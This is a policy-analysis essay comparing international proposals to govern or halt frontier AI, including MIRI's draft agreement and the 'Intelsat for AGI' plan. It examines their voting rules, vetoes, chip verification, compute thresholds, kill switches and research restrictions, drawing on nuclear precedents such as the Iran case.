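Scher and colleagues' *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) does not treat states as equals. An Executive Council would govern the agreement, with the United States and China as its first members. Each Council member would have a veto. With only two members, the Council could act only if both agreed, so each would have half the power on the Banzhaf index.

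The Council would have broad control over AI training. The draft would ban training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> computing operations and require approval for those above 10<sup>22</sup>. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10<sup>24</sup>, so nobody could legally train another model on that scale. Members could change both thresholds after the agreement took effect, and whoever decided on those changes would control which companies and universities could continue their work.

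Other states would join the agreement without automatically getting a seat on the Council. The Council could expand to include states with significant power or particular leverage over AI development. The Netherlands has such leverage because of ASML, while Kenya has none. Scher and colleagues want to keep the number of decision-makers small so that the agreement can adapt quickly. This is consistent with Tsebelis's theory, since each new veto would make change harder.

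Their own estimates imply that some of the excluded countries have bargaining power. They think a Chinese company would catch up about six months into an American pause. If the United States and China both stopped but did not enforce the halt elsewhere, the next developer would probably catch up in a couple of years. The agreement therefore needs the cooperation of the countries closest behind. Those countries could ask for a seat in return, but most of the world has nothing similar to offer.

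A technical body would coordinate the restrictions and the checks on compliance. It could act first, and the Council would review its decisions afterwards. This makes sense for a fast-moving technology, because two rival governments might argue for months about a training method that was already dangerous.

The effect of a veto on such a body depends on what happens when the reviewers disagree. Suppose the technical body lowers a threshold, the United States approves and China objects. If the new threshold stands until the whole Council overturns it, the American veto protects it, and the staff can act freely as long as one of the two governments supports them. The European Court's rulings survived in much the same way. If the threshold lapses unless the whole Council confirms it, China can cancel it by itself. Requiring confirmation is therefore better for controlling the staff but worse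 for stopping dangerous AI.

A veto could also keep the ban in place for a very long time. Scher and colleagues would lift the restrictions once researchers had built up a record over years of solving AI alignment problems and there was agreement that their methods worked. These conditions leave a lot to judgement, so if lifting the ban requires the Council's consent, a government that expected to lose a renewed race could always find the evidence insufficient and keep the ban in place for every country.

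Leaving would be hard for all but the strongest states. The draft lets only parties own or operate AI chips that could contribute to superintelligence without supervision, so a small country that left would lose access to much of modern computing. If the United States or China left, the agreement would probably collapse. Those two countries would in effect have a right to leave that the others lacked, whatever the formal rule on withdrawal.

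Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their plan would give up the American lead in AI and create some openings for authoritarian rule. They think the alternative is worse, because a private company may build superintelligence controlled by perhaps one to ten people. Power is clearly less concentrated when it is held by two governments that can block each other. The plan looks much less favourable to a country that expects to have good models of its own in ten years.

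### The American majority in "Intelsat for AGI"

MacAskill proposes that democracies build AGI together and give the United States most of the control so that it will join. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) calls the project "Intelsat for AGI". Five of its nine founding members would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence. The other four would be the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, included because they are essential to the chip supply chain. China could join later as an ordinary member.

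Votes would be based on share ownership. The United States would hold 52% of the shares, and the other eight founders would split 15%. Another 10% would go to countries in good standing, meaning those that had agreed not to train frontier models on their own. The remaining 23% would be for sale to other countries, companies and individuals, but only countries could vote.

Most decisions would need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. Major decisions, such as what goals to give the AI and when to deploy it, would need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founders. The United States could always block these, but whether it could get the necessary votes alone depends on who owns the other shares.

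| Shares that carry votes | American share of the votes | Does the United States have two thirds alone? |
|---|---|---|
| All 100 | 52 / 100 = 52% | No, it needs about 15 more |
| All except the 23 on sale, because companies bought them | 52 / 77 = 67.5% | Yes |
| Only the founders' 67 | 52 / 67 = 77.6% | Yes |

To keep the United States below two thirds of the votes, other countries must have more than 26 voting shares. The other founders have 15 and countries in good standing receive another 10 for free, so countries would have to buy more than one of the 23 shares on sale. But the free shares might carry no votes, because the project's board would consist of countries with more than 1 per cent of the investment. If every country were in good standing, even India would receive only about 0.9 of a free share, which is too little on its own for a board seat. Without the votes from the free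 shares, countries would need to buy more than 11 of the 23.

Few countries could afford a stake. MacAskill expects the largest training run to cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade, so a 1% stake would cost $10 billion, more than many small countries produce in a year. An American technology company could raise the money much more easily, and any stake it bought would increase the American share of the votes.

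If companies did buy all 23, only the founders' rule would restrain the United States on major decisions. The United States would need five of the other eight founders to agree, with New Zealand's agreement counting as much as Germany's, so any four of them could block a decision.

The draft treaty in MacAskill's appendix leaves out this rule. It requires only two thirds of the votes, so if companies held the shares on sale, the United States could make every major decision by itself. It could decide when to publish a model and which countries were in good standing, and a country that lost that status would be cut off from all AI-related trade. Because amending the treaty is also a major decision, the United States could even remove the protections meant to prevent the AI from being loyal to any single country. A negotiator for Canada or Japan should insist on moving the founders' rule from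 the proposal into the treaty.

The draft has no exit clause either. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state generally cannot leave such a treaty unless the parties meant to allow it or the treaty's nature implies a right to leave. The arrangement would be temporary, since members would have to replace it within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever came first. But the project might build superintelligence in those five years, while members were still bound to it.

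MacAskill acknowledges that the plan lets the United States entrench its dominance, and that the small group of founders is "unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world’s population". He defends it as perhaps the only feasible alternative to one country making all the decisions. Giving five allies a real say over the AI's goals would be a considerable improvement on that, but the treaty as he drafted it would achieve little of this improvement.

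### Split weights and kill switches

A voting rule does little to stop a member from taking the computers, so MacAskill proposes two technical safeguards against the United States seizing the project once it has AGI.

The first concerns the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI system. Anyone with a copy of them and enough chips can run the system. The project would encrypt the weights and give each founder a part. Six of the nine founders would have to agree to unlock them, so any four could block access, and six could unlock the weights even if the United States objected.

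MacAskill proposes this only if it is technically feasible, and there is reason to doubt that it is. A model has to be readable by the chips that run it. Half of the project's computing power would be in the United States, and once the founders had unlocked a model for normal use, whoever controlled the data centers there could try to copy it.

The second safeguard is a set of kill switches, which leaders of all the founding members could use to shut down the data centres. If each leader could act alone, New Zealand's prime minister could stop the most powerful AI project in the world, which is much more power than New Zealand would get from its votes. New Zealand might also threaten a shutdown to extract concessions on an unrelated issue, so the United States would probably want to require several founders to act together. Requiring more founders to agree would prevent blackmail, but it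 would also make it easier for the United States to win over enough allies to block a shutdown.

MacAskill's plan also puts half of the computing power outside the United States, much as Acheson's committee wanted to spread atomic plants among countries. But the partners might have far less time to respond to a seizure than they would have had with atomic plants. A government with AGI might disable the switches and extend its lead before its partners agreed on what to do.

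The draft treaty divides computing power but does not include the split weights or the switches. Partners would benefit from having both working before the project trains anything dangerous, because they will have the most leverage while the United States still needs their chipmaking equipment. MacAskill suggests that they form a coalition before talks with Washington begin.

### How the United States lost its majority in Intelsat

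European governments did the same in the 1960s, when they negotiated as a bloc over Intelsat, the satellite organisation MacAskill's plan is named after. The United States was far ahead in communications satellites and could have built a network alone. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) explains that the United States chose an international system largely to win over developing countries during the Cold War. The United States kept the first talks small, partly because it expected the UN to demand one vote for each country.

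The 1964 agreements gave the United States just over 60 per cent of the votes, based on estimates of telephone traffic. New members would reduce that share, but never below 50.5 per cent. An American company, COMSAT, managed the system.

For 14 kinds of important decision, the United States still needed allies with 12.5 per cent of the votes in addition to its own. For some of these, including budgets and launches, that requirement fell to 8.5 per cent after 60 days without agreement. Canada, Australia and Japan had exactly 8.5 per cent between them, so with their help the United States could then overrule Europe on those decisions. In practice, members made most decisions unanimously.

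This rule protected the allies better than MacAskill's two-thirds requirement because it counted their votes separately, so the United States still had to persuade someone else however large its share became. The same wording in an AGI treaty would solve the problem of shares that companies buy but cannot vote.

American control declined under the permanent agreements, which took effect in 1973. They capped the American share at 40 per cent, and COMSAT handed over management by 1979. Members also gained an assembly in which each country had one vote. Intelsat later lost business to regional satellites and fibre-optic cables, and its members privatised it in 2001.

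The United States accepted this loss of control because it had promised in 1964 to renegotiate, in exchange for a quick agreement on favourable terms. All sides expected the American lead to shrink, and the United States cared most about early decisions, especially which type of satellite to use. It got the system it wanted and gave up its majority after the important choices had been made.

A similar bargain over AGI would depend on the American lead shrinking again. Intelsat also needed other countries to build ground stations or at least allow them, so the United States could never run a global network alone. Today the United States depends even more on foreign suppliers for AI chips, but that could change once it has enough chips to build AGI. If AGI then widened the American lead, the United States would have much less reason to keep a promise to share control. Forethought acknowledges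 that in this case the United States may be less willing to trade later influence for early control.

### Where each text would move power

The table is based on the draft rules and the informal advantages that go with them. For MacAskill's plan, it assumes that the final treaty will include the founders' rule and the technical safeguards.

| Power moves to | WAICO | MIRI's draft | "Intelsat for AGI" |
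|---|---|---|---|
| The international body | A little, unless it can adopt binding rules | A good deal, since its technical body can act before the Council reviews it | A great deal, since it alone may build AGI |
| The strongest states | China gains influence as host and funder, but has no veto | The United States and China, each with a veto | Mainly the United States, with some control for the other founders |
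| National executives | Somewhat, because governments cast the votes | Considerably, because governments monitor chips and researchers | Considerably, because a few leaders oversee AGI |
| Companies | They may give money and win business, but cannot vote | Frontier developers lose the right to train larger models | The chosen developers gain, and their rivals must stop frontier training |

Kenya's position would be very different under the three texts. It has signed WAICO's agreement, which gives its vote the same weight as China's. Under MIRI's draft, it would have no seat on the Council, but it could keep using today's AI, and no government or company could legally build a superintelligence that might dominate Kenya.

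"Intelsat for AGI" would give Kenya about 0.06 per cent of the shares if every country were in good standing. If the project made $10 trillion a year in profit, Kenya would receive about $6 billion, or roughly $100 per Kenyan. That is probably far more than it will ever get from WAICO. But Kenya's stake would be much too small for a board seat, and the countries with seats could stop the payments by voting that Kenya was no longer in good standing.

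## How much central power verification and enforcement need

The voting rules of an AI agreement determine who makes its decisions, but inspectors and enforcers can also take away a good deal of a state's independence. An agreement that limits AI has to assign five tasks: setting the limits, collecting information, judging whether a state has broken the limits, punishing breaches, and changing the limits later. A single body that did all five would be close to the global authority that Caplan and Thiel fear. States have usually divided the tasks, as they did for nuclear weapons.

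### Iran and the division of nuclear enforcement

The Non-Proliferation Treaty sets the basic limit, and each member without nuclear weapons works out the details of inspection with the IAEA. The agency's inspectors collect information, and its 35-state Board of Governors judges by majority vote whether a state has broken its inspection agreement. The Board can cut off the agency's technical help, but only the UN Security Council can order sanctions that bind every country. Changing the treaty requires the consent of all five recognised nuclear powers.

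Iran's case went through these stages slowly. In August 2002 an Iranian opposition group revealed an undeclared enrichment plant at Natanz, and inspectors later concluded that Iran had hidden nuclear work for about 18 years. The Board did not formally find a breach until September 2005, partly because Britain, France and Germany were negotiating with Iran. It reported the case to the Security Council in February 2006, and the Council imposed its first sanctions that December, more than four years after the plant was revealed. A delay that long would be far too long if a state were about to finish a dangerous AI system.

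The United States and the European Union also imposed their own sanctions, which were much harsher than the Council's. Scher and colleagues also cite Stuxnet, a cyberweapon reportedly built by the United States and Israel, which destroyed many of Iran's centrifuges in 2010. In 2015 Iran accepted limits on its programme in exchange for relief from sanctions. The United States left that deal in 2018, although inspectors had reported that Iran was complying, and Iran began to exceed the limits a year later.

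On 12 June 2025 the Board again found Iran in breach, by 19 votes to 3 with 11 abstentions. Israel, which has never joined the treaty, began bombing Iranian nuclear sites the next day, and the United States joined the bombing nine days later. The Security Council had authorised neither attack. Iran then suspended cooperation with the IAEA and the inspectors left, so they could not check what had happened to about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched close to weapons grade.

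Dividing the tasks of gathering intelligence, judging compliance and punishing violations kept the IAEA weak, but it did much less to restrain the United States and Israel, which could do all three themselves. An AI agreement that copied the nuclear regime exactly could still leave a small country exposed to any state strong enough to do the same.

The 2015 deal also contained an unusual way around the Security Council veto. If one of the deal's participants complained of a serious breach, the earlier UN sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted, and a permanent member could veto that vote. Russia and China therefore could not veto the return of sanctions when Britain, France and Germany used the procedure in August 2025, although both refused to recognise the restored sanctions.

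### What MIRI's draft would let inspectors do

The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues starts with a register of chips. Each country would have 120 days to find every cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, and bring it into a declared building. Owners could keep their chips but would need permission to transfer or destroy them, and some would have to move them into a larger data centre and use them remotely. Inspectors would have continuous access, and the technical body that coordinates them could require a site to switch off chips whose work it could not verify. Most of this burden would fall on cloud companies and chipmakers, and very little on people with gaming computers.

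The limits on training reach further into laboratories. Any training run between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> computing operations would need written approval from an American and a Chinese inspector, both physically present, and the developer would have to submit its code and data. Sixteen H100 chips could reach the lower limit in about a week. A university in São Paulo that wanted to train a model above that limit would therefore need permission from two foreign governments. The technical body could exempt safe work, such as medical systems, unless either government vetoed the exemption.

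The draft also restricts research that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, and research on better AI chips. Work on specific applications such as drug discovery would remain unrestricted. Each country would punish violations under its own law, but American and Chinese officials could interview researchers, monitor where they worked and place auditors in some organisations. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading companies have about 5,000 technical staff, whereas the top AI conferences attract about 70,000 people. The number of people monitored would depend heavily on how officials defined the restricted subjects.

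A member that suspected a secret project could ask for a challenge inspection. The country concerned would have to open the site within 24 hours, and in the meantime officials could inspect people and vehicles leaving it. Each inspection would need the consensus of the Executive Council, so only the United States and China could block inspections of their own sites. The draft takes the idea of challenge inspections from the Chemical Weapons Convention, but under that treaty an inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the council votes to stop it.

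Penalties would begin with extra monitoring, loss of hardware and sanctions. As a last resort, any member with "credible evidence" of a forbidden project could sabotage or bomb it, even in a country that had never joined, and the other members would promise not to retaliate. This provision concentrates power more than any other part of the draft, because one government could collect the evidence, judge it and attack. The Council would review the attack afterwards, but since it acts by consensus, the United States or China could presumably block a finding against itself. A country could leave after 12 months' notice, but it would first have to give up or disable its larger chip clusters and its advanced chipmaking equipment.

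Another version of the draft, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, assigns several of the tasks differently. Published online with Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, it would create an agency with its own inspectors and a council of 15 states.

| Task | Nuclear regime | MIRI's draft | The book's version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting the limits | The treaty, and inspection agreements with each state | The agreement | The treaty |
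| Collecting information | IAEA inspectors, with help from national intelligence | National inspectors and intelligence services, above all American and Chinese | The agency's inspectors, with help from national intelligence |
| Judging a breach | 35 states, by majority | The United States and China, by consensus | 15 states, by majority |
| Punishing it | The Security Council, though strong states also act alone | Any member, by force if necessary | Any member, by force if necessary |
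| Changing the limits | An amendment, which any of five states can block | The technical body for 30 days, then only with American and Chinese consent | The agency for 30 days, then only with a majority of the 15 |

Under the book's version, China could not stop an inspection on its own territory if eight other states wanted one. Smaller countries would gain from that, but they would also face a stronger agency. It could track researchers' whereabouts as well as their jobs, and its restrictions would cover research into every kind of AI beyond machine learning. Neither version requires states to ask permission before using force.

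### Why monitoring might have to widen

Scher and colleagues rely on MIRI's argument that monitoring can stay narrow as long as frontier AI needs many specialised chips and a lot of electricity. The argument is a good one for the largest sites. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, calculate that 10,000 H100s draw about 10 megawatts and need cooling equipment that satellites can usually recognise. A site with 1,000 H100s has chillers like those on hospitals and hotels, and 100 fit inside a 12-metre container. The draft's limit is 16 H100s, about 1/600 of the number at a site that satellites can reliably find. To enforce it, governments would have to rely on sales records, informants and searches.

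The draft's training limit is also the strictest of the four that Koopmanschap and Barten compare. One of the others would ban training above 10<sup>25</sup> operations, and the other two would ban it above 10<sup>27</sup>. A higher limit affects far fewer developers but leaves less margin for error.

Better algorithms would make narrow monitoring harder under any of these limits. Suppose that training a dangerous system takes 10,000 H100s today, and that the compute needed halves every *h* months. After *t* months, a developer could train an equally dangerous system in the same time with

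10,000 × 2<sup>−t/h</sup> chips.

The table applies this formula to low, middle and high estimates of the rate.

| Yearly fall in the compute needed | Halving time (*h*) | Chips needed after one year | Time until 16 chips are enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| To a third | 7.6 months | 3,333 | 5.9 years |
| To a tenth | 3.6 months | 1,000 | 2.8 years |
| To a sixtieth | 2.0 months | 167 | 1.6 years |

The lowest rate has the most support. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, revised in February 2026, lists three estimates in which the compute needed to reach a given capability halves every six to eight months. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* estimates that it falls several-fold each year, and possibly tenfold or more. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gives the highest figure, based on how little compute later models needed to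 match earlier ones. That rate is probably too fast for this calculation, because a later developer can train on a stronger model's answers, while the developer of the first dangerous system would have no equally capable model to copy.

Even the lowest rate may overstate what a small cluster could do. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 88 per cent of its estimated efficiency gains between 2017 and 2023 to two changes whose benefits grow with scale, so a developer with few chips gains less from them. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* describes research suggesting that the largest advances took a lot of compute to develop and test. If so, a cap on compute would also slow the algorithmic progress that could make the cap useless.

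Waiting would make the inspectors' work harder in any case. The total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is growing by a factor of 2.5 a year, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*. Developers are also getting better at training one model on computers in several places, which could let them combine clusters that are each too small to require registration.

Existing models are a further problem. The draft lets people keep using them because, in August 2025, Scher and colleagues judged that they could do little to speed up the development of superintelligence. METR later found that AI was already accelerating research at Anthropic, which makes that judgement look out of date. If today's models can help design better ones, inspectors would have to monitor what people use them for as well as how many chips they own, which would extend monitoring much further into ordinary offices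 and homes.

### Dividing the work of inspection

States can check on one another without handing the job to a single agency. MIRI's draft relies mostly on each member's own intelligence services, and members would promise not to interfere with one another's satellites or hide forbidden work from them. The United States and China would receive everything the technical body learned, so neither could use the body to hide evidence. The draft gives no other member the same access. It would also require members to protect whistleblowers and offer them asylum, which could expose projects that satellites cannot detect.

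Inspectors from rival states have a strong reason to look carefully, but a government can try to keep the best ones out. Iran barred several of the IAEA's most experienced inspectors in 2023. Under the draft, the inspected country and the country that requested the inspection would both have to approve the team. Agreeing on lists of inspectors in advance would make it harder for either country to cause delay by withholding approval.

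Researchers are also working on checks that would reveal less about a company's models. In one, chips save snapshots of a model during training, and the developer gives inspectors coded fingerprints of them. Inspectors later rerun a few short stretches of the training, on computers that both sides trust, to see whether the results match. Another check measures how quickly a chip answers a coded message. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that answers within 10 milliseconds must be within 1,500 kilometres of the sender.

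These methods are at very different stages. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rates 20 mechanisms for controlling chips.

| Readiness in 2026 | Examples |
|---|---|
| Usable now | On-site inspections, cloud companies' billing records, rough monitoring of electricity use |
| Needs engineering | Location checks by response time, a register of chips |
| Needs research | Meters inside chips that count operations, proof of what a developer trained, remote off-switches |
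| Speculative | Training runs that start only after several governments have approved them electronically |

Most of the methods ready for use give inspectors direct access to buildings and business records, while most of those that could protect secrets or divide control among governments are years away. Ansari cites an estimate that meters inside chips would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread. An agreement signed soon would therefore need more intrusive inspection than one signed in the 2030s, but by then better algorithms might have made inspecting chips much less useful.

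Governments could test some verification methods before they negotiate a treaty. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes using American export controls as a trial. For example, officials could give a buyer short notice to return a few randomly chosen chips, which a smuggler would no longer have. Such checks detect violations without giving the inspector any power to punish them.

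Time limits and courts could also restrain inspectors. Under MIRI's draft, emergency changes to the agreement's limits lapse after 30 days unless the Council approves them. The agreement would have no expiry date, only a review conference every three years. An expiry date for the whole agreement would let either of the two leading states end the ban by declining to renew it. Members could avoid this by keeping the cap on training permanent and making only the most intrusive powers, such as monitoring researchers' jobs, expire unless renewed.

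The draft creates no court. A researcher could ask the technical body to clarify or change a restriction, but only governments could start a formal dispute, and the Council would decide it. Yassin Kadi was in a similar position after the Security Council ordered his assets frozen. An independent tribunal could review such cases without delaying an urgent halt if the restriction stayed in force until the tribunal ruled.

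### Restrictions on research and open models

Research restrictions are the hardest part of the plan to reconcile with limited power, because they apply to what people think about and publish. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that such restrictions are normally a bad idea, but argue that a limit on chips would fail without them, since one good idea can undo years of restraint. They cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed about sevenfold. They also see the restrictions as a way to protect privacy, since governments might otherwise have to monitor home computers.

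They cite American nuclear law as a precedent. Since 1946 it has treated information about designing nuclear weapons as secret from the moment anyone, even a private citizen, produces it. But the courts have never fully tested the law. In 1979 the government tried to stop a magazine from printing an article about the hydrogen bomb, but dropped the case after a newspaper published similar information.

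Efforts to keep research secret have a mixed record, even in wartime. Hatz reviews research on the physicist Leó Szilárd, who tried to keep nuclear fission research secret before the bomb existed, with limited or ambiguous success. Soviet spies later obtained secrets from the Manhattan Project, which had far tighter security than any AI company. Restrictions on AI research might slow the spread of ideas, but a determined government could probably still get some of them.

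Deciding which research to restrict would also be hard. In 2017 researchers interested in AI safety helped develop a way to train AI on human judgements, and OpenAI later used it to turn a language model into ChatGPT. Officials enforcing the draft might have banned that work for making AI more capable or encouraged it for making AI safer. Whoever made these decisions would have great influence over science, and companies that already had the best methods would face fewer challengers.

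Rules aimed at human researchers would also be far less effective once AI systems could do the research, as Barnett (2026) points out in *The Closing Window*. Governments would then have to control the systems too.

Open-weight models raise a similar conflict. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but Barnett notes that a cluster of only a few chips can run it. The largest open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive, and nobody can prove that every copy of a model is gone. If a developer released a dangerous model, governments would have to watch even small clusters, so Barnett considers it much less intrusive to prevent the training and release of such models.

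MIRI's draft does not ban open models as such. People could keep using existing ones but could not retrain them with more than 10<sup>23</sup> operations. Barnett's definition of a dangerous model is much broader, because it includes any model that someone could modify into a dangerous one. Depending on who applied it, this definition could cover most of the capable open models.

Those models are among the strongest forces spreading power over AI. A ban on future releases would leave many hospitals and small countries dependent on either an ageing model or a supplier that could cut them off. Narayanan and Kapoor would rely on resilience instead of such limits, but that doesn't address the concern of anyone who believes a single released model could kill everybody.

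Barnett wants governments to prepare early, by tracking chips and developing ways to monitor them, because nobody can reliably tell in advance when a model will become dangerous. These steps would cost relatively little now and would not commit anyone to a halt. Opponents can reply that monitoring systems held in reserve pose a milder form of the "turnkey totalitarianism" risk that Bostrom warned about.
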